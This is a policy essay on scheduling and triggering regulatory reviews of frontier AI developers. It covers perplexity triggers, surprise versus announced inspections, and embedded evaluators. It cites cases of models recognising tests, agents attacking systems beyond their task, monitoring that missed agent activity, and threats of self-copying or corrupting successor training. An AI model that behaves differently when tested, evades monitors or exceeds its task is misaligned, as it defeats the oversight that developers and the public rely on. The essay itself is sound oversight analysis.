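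An index that combines many tests stays useful for longer than a single test. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the faster growth began in April 2024. Confirming that progress has sped up takes several later models, but a single large jump is visible at once, so such a jump should trigger a review.

Tests of whether a model behaves well are less reliable. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described a study of 19 such alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A bad result on an alignment test should still bring a review forward, but no review should ever be postponed because of a good one.

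The threshold for *further training* should apply to all the training since the last full review. If it applied to each update separately, a developer could keep every update just below the limit.

*Wider internal deployment and new permissions* are probably the most useful triggers because they are decisions that leave a record. A reviewer can check whether AI agents have permission to change the company's training code without estimating anything. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so if Anthropic gave it access on the first day, it could finish that test during the wait but would have time for little else.

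*The share of research done by AI* could give warning of faster progress, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some colleagues at METR disagreed. Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in Anthropic's survey, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

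A fixed threshold works poorly for AI's acceleration of research because the estimates are so uncertain. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A trigger set at 2 would not have gone off, although METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. This signal is therefore better for deciding how often to review a developer than for triggering a single review.

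*Incidents and near misses* are strong evidence that a safeguard has failed. But a developer finds only the incidents it looks for, so if the trigger were the number of incidents, a developer could avoid review by searching less. It would be better to base the trigger on the severity of each incident, and to treat a failure to carry out agreed searches as a separate trigger. A serious incident at one developer should also prompt a targeted check at the others, because Anthropic began its own search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

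*Security breaches* need a review even when the damage is done, because other models may have the same weakness. The regulator should accept reports from outside the company, because intruders try to stay hidden and a supplier or a government agency may notice them first.

*Departures of safety staff* are hard to interpret, because most people who change jobs have ordinary reasons and say little. But in May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI left within days of each other, and one of them, Jan Leike, publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products. A cluster of departures justifies confidential interviews with the people who left, to find out whether a larger review is necessary.

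*Missed commitments* are easy to check if they have a date. Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 would justify questioning the company, but not a review. Repeated lateness would suggest weak management. Weakening a commitment should also count, because developers could otherwise avoid missing a deadline by changing it. Delays for safety should not count, because penalizing them would discourage developers from making them. Landymore reports, for example, that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

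For most of the nine signals, the developer has the best, and often the only, data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk assessment relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and survey results. Full reviews should therefore check a sample of the figures behind the triggers, as bank examiners check a bank's reports against its loan files.

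### Perplexity as a test case

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single number that could serve as a trigger. A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of text, or token, in a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

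and its perplexity is e^L. Lower numbers mean better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing the toss of a fair coin.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

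OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity (the *L* in the formula) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Suppose that a regulator had called a review after every fall of 0.05. The gap between reviews would have been

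12 × 0.05 / 0.022 ≈ 27 months

at the old rate, and 12 × 0.05 / 0.156 ≈ 3.8 months at the new one. The trigger would have responded to the acceleration of 2026 without anyone having to change the rule.

It would have missed most of the progress before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training.

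Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in reply on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

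In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this result applies to companies such as OpenAI. If it does, a review trigger based on perplexity would miss around half of their progress.

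A developer could also manipulate its model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives real text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones might involve the training data or the way the model divides text into tokens. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities that the developer had hidden.

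Some of the objections matter less for a trigger than for a limit. As Lorica explains, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and give them time to find better training methods that they could use later. A developer that reaches a trigger only has to accept a review, so it has less reason to change its research or falsify the figure. Differences in text and tokens make it hard to compare companies, but a trigger only requires comparing a developer's new model with its last one.

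Perplexity is worth including as a trigger, as long as a second trigger covers abilities that come from later training. Either one should be enough to start a targeted review, because each covers progress that the other can miss. Reviewers should also keep the test text secret and use a larger sample than OpenAI's, which Mowshowitz notes was small.

### When there is no settled measure of risk

The perplexity debate was about how to measure capability, but the risk that people lose control of AI is harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. The companies' claims are also too vague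 to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

There is a serious objection to any trigger that claims to measure loss-of-control risk. A regulator that called a review only when a "risk score" reached some level would be relying on a number that nobody knows how to calculate.

But a trigger doesn't have to measure risk. It only has to show that the company has changed enough to put the last review's conclusion in doubt. Many such changes are matters of fact, such as whether a developer has started a training run above a certain size or let its agents approve their own code. Once a trigger is met, a reviewer can do the open-ended investigation that Cotra recommends. Cotra also sees some value in simple measures. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity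 "a natural metric to track".

This reply answers only part of the objection. Somebody still has to decide which changes matter and how large they must be, and AI has no equivalent of the 1,193 failures that the FDIC used to test its bank signals, so the first thresholds will be guesses. A regulator could improve them by recording every alarm, what the review found, and every material change that no alarm preceded. If it published those records, outsiders could check whether its triggers worked.

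### How many alarms will be real

Even a good signal produces false alarms, and their share depends on how often real changes happen. Suppose that a regulator checks a signal once a month. It catches 80% of material changes and gives a false alarm in 10% of the months without one. If *r* is the chance of a material change in a given month, the share of alarms that are real is

0.8r / (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r)).

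A developer with four changes a year has *r* = 1/3, and one with a change every two years has *r* = 1/24.

| | Four changes a year | One change every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms per year | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| False alarms per year | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 80% | 26% |
| Missed changes per year | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The signal is equally accurate in both columns. At the fast-changing developer, a reviewer who responds to every alarm usually finds something. At the slower one, about three alarms in four are false, and staff on both sides may start to ignore them. The FDIC's 1988 test also caught 80% of failures, but only about one bank in 80 failed, so almost every warning was false.

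Adding a second signal can either catch more changes or reduce false alarms. If both signals have these error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, starting a review when either one fires catches 96% of changes but raises the chance of a false alarm in a quiet month to 19%. Waiting for both cuts that chance to 1% but catches only 64% of changes. For the slower developer, 18% of alarms are real when either signal is enough, compared with 74% when both are required.

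A regulator can use both rules by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm could lead to written questions and a request for data within a few days, much as bank supervisors ask for an explanation first. Two alarms, or a poor answer, would lead to a targeted review. Some events, such as the theft of model weights or a decision to let AI agents run research without human approval, are serious enough for the regulator to go straight to a targeted review. Errors in the two signals will often be related because the same company supplies the data for both, so the real gain will be smaller than in these figures.

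The signal still misses a fifth of changes. If a developer makes four changes a year, the signal misses one every 15 months, and without a baseline interval no review would be scheduled to find it. Repeating the check next month may not help, because a signal tends to miss the same kinds of change each time. For example, a monthly perplexity figure would never show that an existing model had been given new permissions.

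If triggers worked this well, they could justify a longer baseline interval. Full reviews would have to find only the 0.8 changes a year that the signal missed, instead of all four. Under the cost rule, the best interval would then grow by a factor of √5, from 1.9 months to 4.2 if a review cost $1 million, and from 6 months to about 13 if it cost $10 million. But the 80% catch rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for any AI signal. The only way to measure it is to carry out full reviews on schedule, even when no signal has fired, and count the changes that the signals missed.

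## Decide whether the developer knows the date

If a developer knows when its next full review will start, its staff can gather records, set up accounts for the reviewers and keep the right engineers free. But the developer can also behave well only around the time of the review. Random or unannounced reviews make that harder, though they disrupt more work and leave uneven gaps between reviews.

### A small inspection game

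Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a month to run, and that the developer loses $10 million if a check finds the safeguard switched off. Each check costs the regulator $1 million, and finding a lapse saves the public $4 million. Let *p* be the chance of a check in any month and *q* the chance that the developer switches the safeguard off. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when

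10p = 2, so p = 20%

4q = 1, so q = 25%.

If the regulator can commit to checking slightly more than 20% of months, chosen at random, the developer does best by leaving the safeguard on all the time. If the regulator checks one month in five and announces the month in advance, the developer runs the safeguard in that month and turns it off in the other four, saving $2 million in each of those four. The safeguard is then off 80% of the time, even though the regulator does almost as many checks.

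Keeping the date secret works only if there are enough checks. With a random check in one month out of ten, the expected penalty is $1 million a month, less than the saving, so the developer would never run the safeguard. Announcing the date would at least get the developer to run it in the month of the check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) attributes the same conclusion to the economist Lazear, who found in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

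### What the regulator wants from the review

The game leaves out what a regulator learns from a check. Varas and his co-authors include this in their model, where a firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any moment. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and each inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. There are no fines, and the regulator commits to its inspection policy in advance.

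The firm makes an effort today only if the next inspection is likely to come before the benefit has faded. If *T* is the time until that inspection, the condition is

average of e^(−aT) ≥ b,

where *a* combines the rate at which the benefit fades with the firm's impatience, and *b* is higher when effort is more expensive. The condition must hold at every moment, including the day after an inspection.

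If *a* = 2 per year and *b* = 0.5, inspections on fixed dates can be at most (ln 2)/2 years, or 4.2 months, apart, which means 2.9 inspections a year. With random inspections at a constant rate of *m* a year, the average is *m*/(*m* + 2), which reaches 0.5 at *m* = 2, so two inspections a year are enough. The fixed schedule requires more because the firm must be motivated even just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away.

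Fixed dates are better if the regulator mainly wants information, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues find that if both aims matter, the best policy starts with a "holiday" from inspections after each one. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at a constant random rate. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a typical case for random inspection and aircraft safety as one for fixed dates.

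A full review of an AI developer is more like an aircraft check, because it mainly aims to find out what the AI systems can do and whether the safeguards work. Keeping the safeguards running every day is more like restaurant hygiene. The model's assumption about reputation fits AI less well, since a developer that can redact a report may lose little from a bad result.

### When a lapse leaves a trace

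In that model, an inspector sees only the firm's present condition. A firm that cut corners in March and recovered by June would pass a June inspection. But if the March lapse left permanent evidence, the June inspection could still lead to a penalty, and surprise would matter less. In the simplest case, where every inspection finds any past lapse and nothing else ends the project, fixed and random dates work equally well.

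The balance changes if the project can end before the inspection. Suppose that a success can come only while the firm is working properly, and a breakdown only while it is neglecting its work. The inspector closes the project on finding any past neglect. The better schedule then depends on which rate the firm's effort changes more:

- If effort mainly speeds up success, fixed dates are cheaper. Neglect prolongs the project, so it will probably still be running when the inspector arrives.
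- If effort mainly prevents breakdowns, random dates are cheaper. A neglected project may break down before a distant fixed date, so that date is a weak threat, whereas a random inspection could come first.

Safety work at an AI developer mostly belongs to the second group. However, if inspections can miss evidence, a second inspection soon after the first will probably miss the same evidence. That favours spacing inspections out, and fixed dates are still best unless effort prevents breakdowns very effectively.

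The need to encourage self-reporting is another argument for fixed dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a regulator that wants a firm to comply and to admit when it hasn't. The best policy in its model is to inspect periodically and suspend inspections while the firm reports a breach. An AI regulator should adopt the periodic inspections but not the suspensions, because a serious incident at a developer is a reason to look more closely.

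### What a constant random rate means

If random reviews arrive on average every six months, the chance of one in the next month is

1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 15%.

This is true whether the last review was yesterday or a year ago. The chance of waiting at least *s* + *t* months, given that *s* have already passed, is e^(−(s+t)/6) / e^(−s/6) = e^(−t/6), which doesn't depend on *s*. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls this "memoryless" property clearly desirable and shows how to schedule five inspectors so that the gaps between visits are nearly memoryless.

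The drawback of a purely random schedule is that it can't guarantee a visit within any set period. About 37% of gaps would exceed six months, and 14% would exceed a year. Adding a deadline makes the dates more predictable. If the regulator must visit once in every six-month window and the first five months pass without a visit, the developer knows that one will come in the sixth.

Random timing also doesn't improve the chance of catching accidents. If a safeguard fails by mistake for one month, a fixed check every six months has a 16.7% chance of falling within that month, compared with 15.4% for random checks at the same average rate. If a developer deliberately switches the safeguard off for a month between fixed checks, those checks have no chance of catching it, but random checks still have a 15.4% chance. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters would have overlapped with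 at least one fixed six-monthly check. Random checks would have had a 16% chance of missing it.

### Surprise inspections of Italian banks

The most detailed evidence on surprise inspections comes from small mutual banks in Italy. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) covers the Bank of Italy's inspections of these banks from 2010 to 2017. The banks did not know whether or when inspectors would come. In each inspection, a team of about five people spent an average of 66 days at the bank, where they could read loan applications and the bank's emails with borrowers.

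Each year the Bank of Italy identified about 143 banks as eligible for inspection, tending to pick the weaker ones. It ranked them by computer and inspected about 77, leaving out the others mainly because it had too few inspectors in their part of the country. The study compared the two groups, which should otherwise have differed only by chance, before and after the inspections.

Inspected banks classified about 3.6% more loans as non-performing than the other eligible banks did. The increase came within a quarter of the inspection, which suggests that inspectors made the banks admit to bad loans they had been hiding. Passalacqua and colleagues add up the effect over four quarters to get 12%, but this probably counts the same loans several times, because they measured the total stock of bad loans rather than new ones. Inspected banks also cut their lending by about 2.3%, mainly by lending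 less to failing firms, and lending recovered after seven quarters.

The selection was not perfectly random. The ranking formula is secret, and supervisors added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after tip-offs. But the results were similar when the study compared inspected banks only with banks inspected in other months.

The study's main weakness for scheduling reviews is that every inspection was a surprise. It shows that inspections uncover hidden losses, but not that announced ones would have uncovered less. A bank that had just been inspected could also probably rule out another inspection for a year, because the shortest gap between inspections of the same bank was 518 days.

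### Where surprise makes a difference

US bank examinations are announced well in advance, yet they uncover losses. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, measured how often banks corrected the income or capital they had already reported. Corrections rose slightly in the two months before an examination, then jumped in the month of the examination and just after it. Among banks that alternated between federal and state examiners, corrections were more common after the stricter federal examinations, although the banks expected both. This suggests examiners caused at least some of the corrections.

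In a trial reported in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't test whether the threat of a surprise inspection improves care between inspections, as *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* points out. Australia now requires short-notice hospital assessments, for example with 48 hours' warning.

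The evidence for surprise reviews is stronger when a firm can change its behavior quickly. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations recorded pollution only once every six days, on publicly known dates. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the rest. According to Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*, the air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The difference is small, but Zou traced it to short-term cuts in pollution, especially when a city risked breaking the limits.

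Banks did something similar when the European Central Bank announced a large review of their assets. *Stressed Banks?* found that they cut their riskier securities and lending after the announcement. After the review, they bought risky securities again but did not return to riskier lending. Banks can sell and buy back securities quickly, but a loan can last for years.

Surprise therefore seems to matter most for things a firm can switch on and off around a visit, and less for old loans and other lasting evidence, which an inspector can find on any date.

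### What an AI developer can arrange for a visit

Some of an AI developer's evidence is easy to manipulate, and some is not. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents and influence how its staff behave. They also think surprise adds little where the evidence is hard to manipulate.

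| Evidence | What a developer could do before a known date | How a reviewer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and risk reports | Polish them or fill gaps | Ask for earlier versions with dates |
| Staff | Choose who is available and rehearse answers | Choose the interviewees |
| Model under test | Supply a more cautious version | Compare it with the one staff use |
| Live safeguards | Switch them on, or restrict AI agents for the week | Check on random days |
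| Logs of what agents did | Very little, unless it can edit or delete them | Keep proof of what the logs contained |
| Training records and saved versions of a model | Very little, unless it can delete them | Require the developer to keep them for a set time |

A developer's logs are the closest thing to a bank's old loan files. The developer could send the reviewer a daily "hash" of its logs, a short code that no longer matches the logs if anyone edits them later. The reviewer would learn nothing about the logs' contents until it asked for them, so this would reveal few secrets.

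A log can still be incomplete. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents in March 2026 and found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. Reviewers should compare logs with a separate record, such as one of the computing power each team used.

### A model may recognise the test

Hiding the review date from the developer doesn't make a test harder for the model to recognise, because the model responds to the text and tools in front of it, and an artificial-looking test looks just as artificial when it is unannounced. Charnock and colleagues report that during one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. But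 recognising a test does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it.

Saved versions from the middle of training can help reviewers, because a model may show a bad tendency openly at first and later stop. Reviewers can also read random samples of real work, which the model had no reason to treat as a test. More realistic tests help too. Anthropic's automated checks found no severe misalignment in a model trained to seek high scores, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

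### Announce the review but not the sample

The best design for AI is probably a full review on a known date, with random checks of records from the period since the last review. A known date guarantees the baseline interval and lets both sides plan. During the review, the reviewers should choose past days at random and ask for the logs from those days. The developer would know when the reviewers were coming, but not which of the previous 180 days they would examine.

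The random checks are for live safeguards and agents' permissions, which a developer can change quickly. If the checks came every two months on average, the chance of at least one in the next month would be 39%, almost twice the 20% needed to deter a lapse in the inspection game. But if each check had only a 40% chance of finding the lapse, the monthly chance of catching it would be about 18%, and the developer could still gain by cheating.

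Unannounced visits are hard to organise. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need to vet the visitors, prepare secure devices and perhaps pause a large training run. A request for records avoids most of this, particularly if the developer has vetted the reviewers in advance. The developer could have 48 hours to respond, as in the Australian example, which is enough time to find the files but not to invent a convincing set. Checking five developers every two months would mean 30 checks a year. If each took two people two days, the total would be 120 working days, or roughly half of one person's working year.

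Random checks should continue right after a full review. A pause makes sense when the regulator wants new information, but these checks are meant to stop a developer from relaxing as soon as the reviewers leave. Reviewers who work inside the company all year would largely avoid the problem, because the developer would have no visit to prepare for.

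## Decide when to keep reviewers inside the company

Government examiners have worked full time inside the largest US banks for about forty years. AI developers began admitting outside evaluators under similar arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Experience at the banks gives good reasons both to copy the practice and to limit it.

### How resident examiners work

In the 1980s the OCC began assigning examiners full time to the 11 largest national banks, which were too big and too varied for one annual visit. The Federal Reserve also keeps a dedicated team for each of the largest banking groups.

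An examiner-in-charge leads the OCC's team, which includes specialists in areas such as lending, trading and technology. At JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, the OCC had about 65 examiners in 2012, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 40 more. The law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They get most of their information from routine work, such as reading the reports that managers receive, checking the work of the bank's own auditors and meeting the head of each business.

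The team writes a plan for each 12-month cycle, made up mostly of targeted reviews, for example of the bank's mortgage lending or of the model it uses to estimate trading losses. The team can change the plan when it has a new concern. At the end of the cycle, it combines the results into one report and one CAMELS rating, so a full review of a very large bank consists of smaller reviews done over the year.

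Two rules are meant to keep examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise. The OCC moves the examiner-in-charge to another post after at most five years. Since 2004, federal law has also barred senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. Congress passed that law after the former head of the OCC's team at Riggs Bank, which had serious failings in its checks for money laundering, took a job there.

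Resident examiners don't run the bank or approve its trades. They can tell managers to fix a problem, but senior officials at their agency must approve a fine or legal order. They also can't publish what they find.

### What the examiners at JPMorgan missed

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built positions so large that other traders nicknamed one of its London staff the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the findings of its inquiry in March 2013.

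The positions tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value, although the bank had told the OCC in January that it planned to reduce them. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The OCC received routine reports of those breaches but didn't follow up on them, and it didn't follow up when some of the usual data on the office stopped arriving. In April, its examiners learned from newspaper articles how large the positions were.

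The regulators had put their people in businesses they considered riskier, and had no one in the Chief Investment Office. Both agencies had come close to finding the problem earlier. In December 2010 the OCC told the office to document its investment decisions better, but the head of the office objected strongly and the OCC didn't make sure the change happened. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that New York Fed staff had recommended a full examination of the office in 2009, but that it never took place. The New York Fed then lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation.

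The Senate staff investigated after the loss was known, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were. But a lack of access can't explain much of this failure, because the examiners had access and used it in the wrong part of the bank.

An embedded team at an AI developer could make the same mistake if it sits with the safety staff while the most important changes happen in a training team. The embedded team should choose for itself where to look and treat a missing report as a trigger for a review. At JPMorgan, the gap in the data was a warning that people could notice without financial expertise.

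### Why examiners may defer to the bank

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little with what they knew before the 2008 crisis. Beim and a small team of Fed staff interviewed about two dozen people. They heard that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, looked less hard for problems as a result, and didn't press banks to fix the ones they found. One interviewee said they saw this "regulatory capture" set in within three weeks of starting work with a bank's team.

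Some of the causes had nothing to do with where examiners worked. Staff told Beim that the Fed prized consensus and that people feared contradicting their superiors. Beim also had no comparison group of supervisors who worked off-site, so the study can't separate the effect of working on-site at a bank from the effect of working for the New York Fed.

In 2013, the OCC invited a team with senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work at large and midsize banks. The reviewers saw the value of knowing a bank well, but they warned that examiners who spent years in a bank's offices could come to see things as its managers did. They also wanted the OCC to compare large banks with one another more systematically. Supervisors in those three countries mostly work from their own offices and visit banks, and none of the countries' largest banks failed in 2008. This is weak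 evidence against resident examiners, because those banks also did simpler business than the largest US banks.

Both agencies kept their dedicated teams but changed how the teams worked. In 2010 the Federal Reserve gave a committee led from Washington more control over supervising the largest firms, which made it harder for one regional office to treat a bank leniently. In 2014 the OCC announced that it would rotate examiners more regularly, expand the group of experts who compare banks, and move some examiners out of banks' offices.

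The bank-rating study by Beyhaghi and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that being on-site makes examiners defer to the bank. Deference should have kept their ratings closer to what the bank's figures predicted, but the ratings departed further. The study covered ordinary examinations, though, and a few weeks in a bank may not have the same effect as a few years.

Rotating reviewers limits how much they defer to the company, but the team loses knowledge, as the New York Fed found in 2011. If a new reviewer needs three months to become useful, replacing everyone every year wastes a quarter of the team's time, compared with an eighth for every two years and a twentieth for every five. AI developers change so fast that much of what a reviewer learns is out of date after two years, so two years is probably a better limit than five. Reviewers should rotate at different times so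 that the team never loses all its knowledge at once.

### Why testing the final version is too late

The main argument for placing reviewers inside AI developers is timing. Outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who oversee them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task.

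Apollo gives three reasons why the final version is the wrong place to look:

- Some of the worst dangers come from internal deployment. A misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developer's, might start running copies of itself without permission inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on how the company behaves as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do when they see something worrying.
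- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. Still, the first two reasons are hard to dispute. In the earlier 2027 timetable, the developer used its model internally for two months before release, and a test of the final version would have missed that entire period.

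The argument shows that reviewers need to see a model earlier, but not that they need to be based inside the company permanently. A targeted review when internal use begins would also be early enough for many problems. Keeping reviewers inside the company is more valuable when nobody can predict which stage of development will matter. It also lets them hear about decisions that staff never write down.

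### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since a company could presumably keep it by hiring an ordinary auditor for a few weeks.

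The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to watch embedded teams at work, and another would have barred an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

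The second proposal would have removed one of the main advantages of outside reviewers, their ability to compare companies. The OCC's foreign reviewers had asked for more comparison, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A better rule would let the organisation work at both companies with separate teams, and have senior staff compare results that contain no trade secrets.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that the team's access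 to internal tools is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

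The most detailed public terms show how much the agreements differ.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | How long | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company works | Ongoing | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Part of a five-year investment | Less than METR can |
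| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control during training, testing or internal use | Four months | Public reports, including the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which its team of six will study whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect it from the model's reasoning. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizon of the best models will slightly more than double during the project. The team could therefore watch a new model from training to internal use, which no review of a finished model can do.

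The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive. From early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

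The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo's timing argument is about those models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the published report would omit the finding, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the complete version. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

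The funding differs in each case. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but uses its models for free. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the leading developers. Anthropic conceded that nobody had settled how to fund such work or what access evaluators should have.

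No law requires any of these arrangements to continue. The evaluators can leave, and the companies can withdraw access or decline to renew it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

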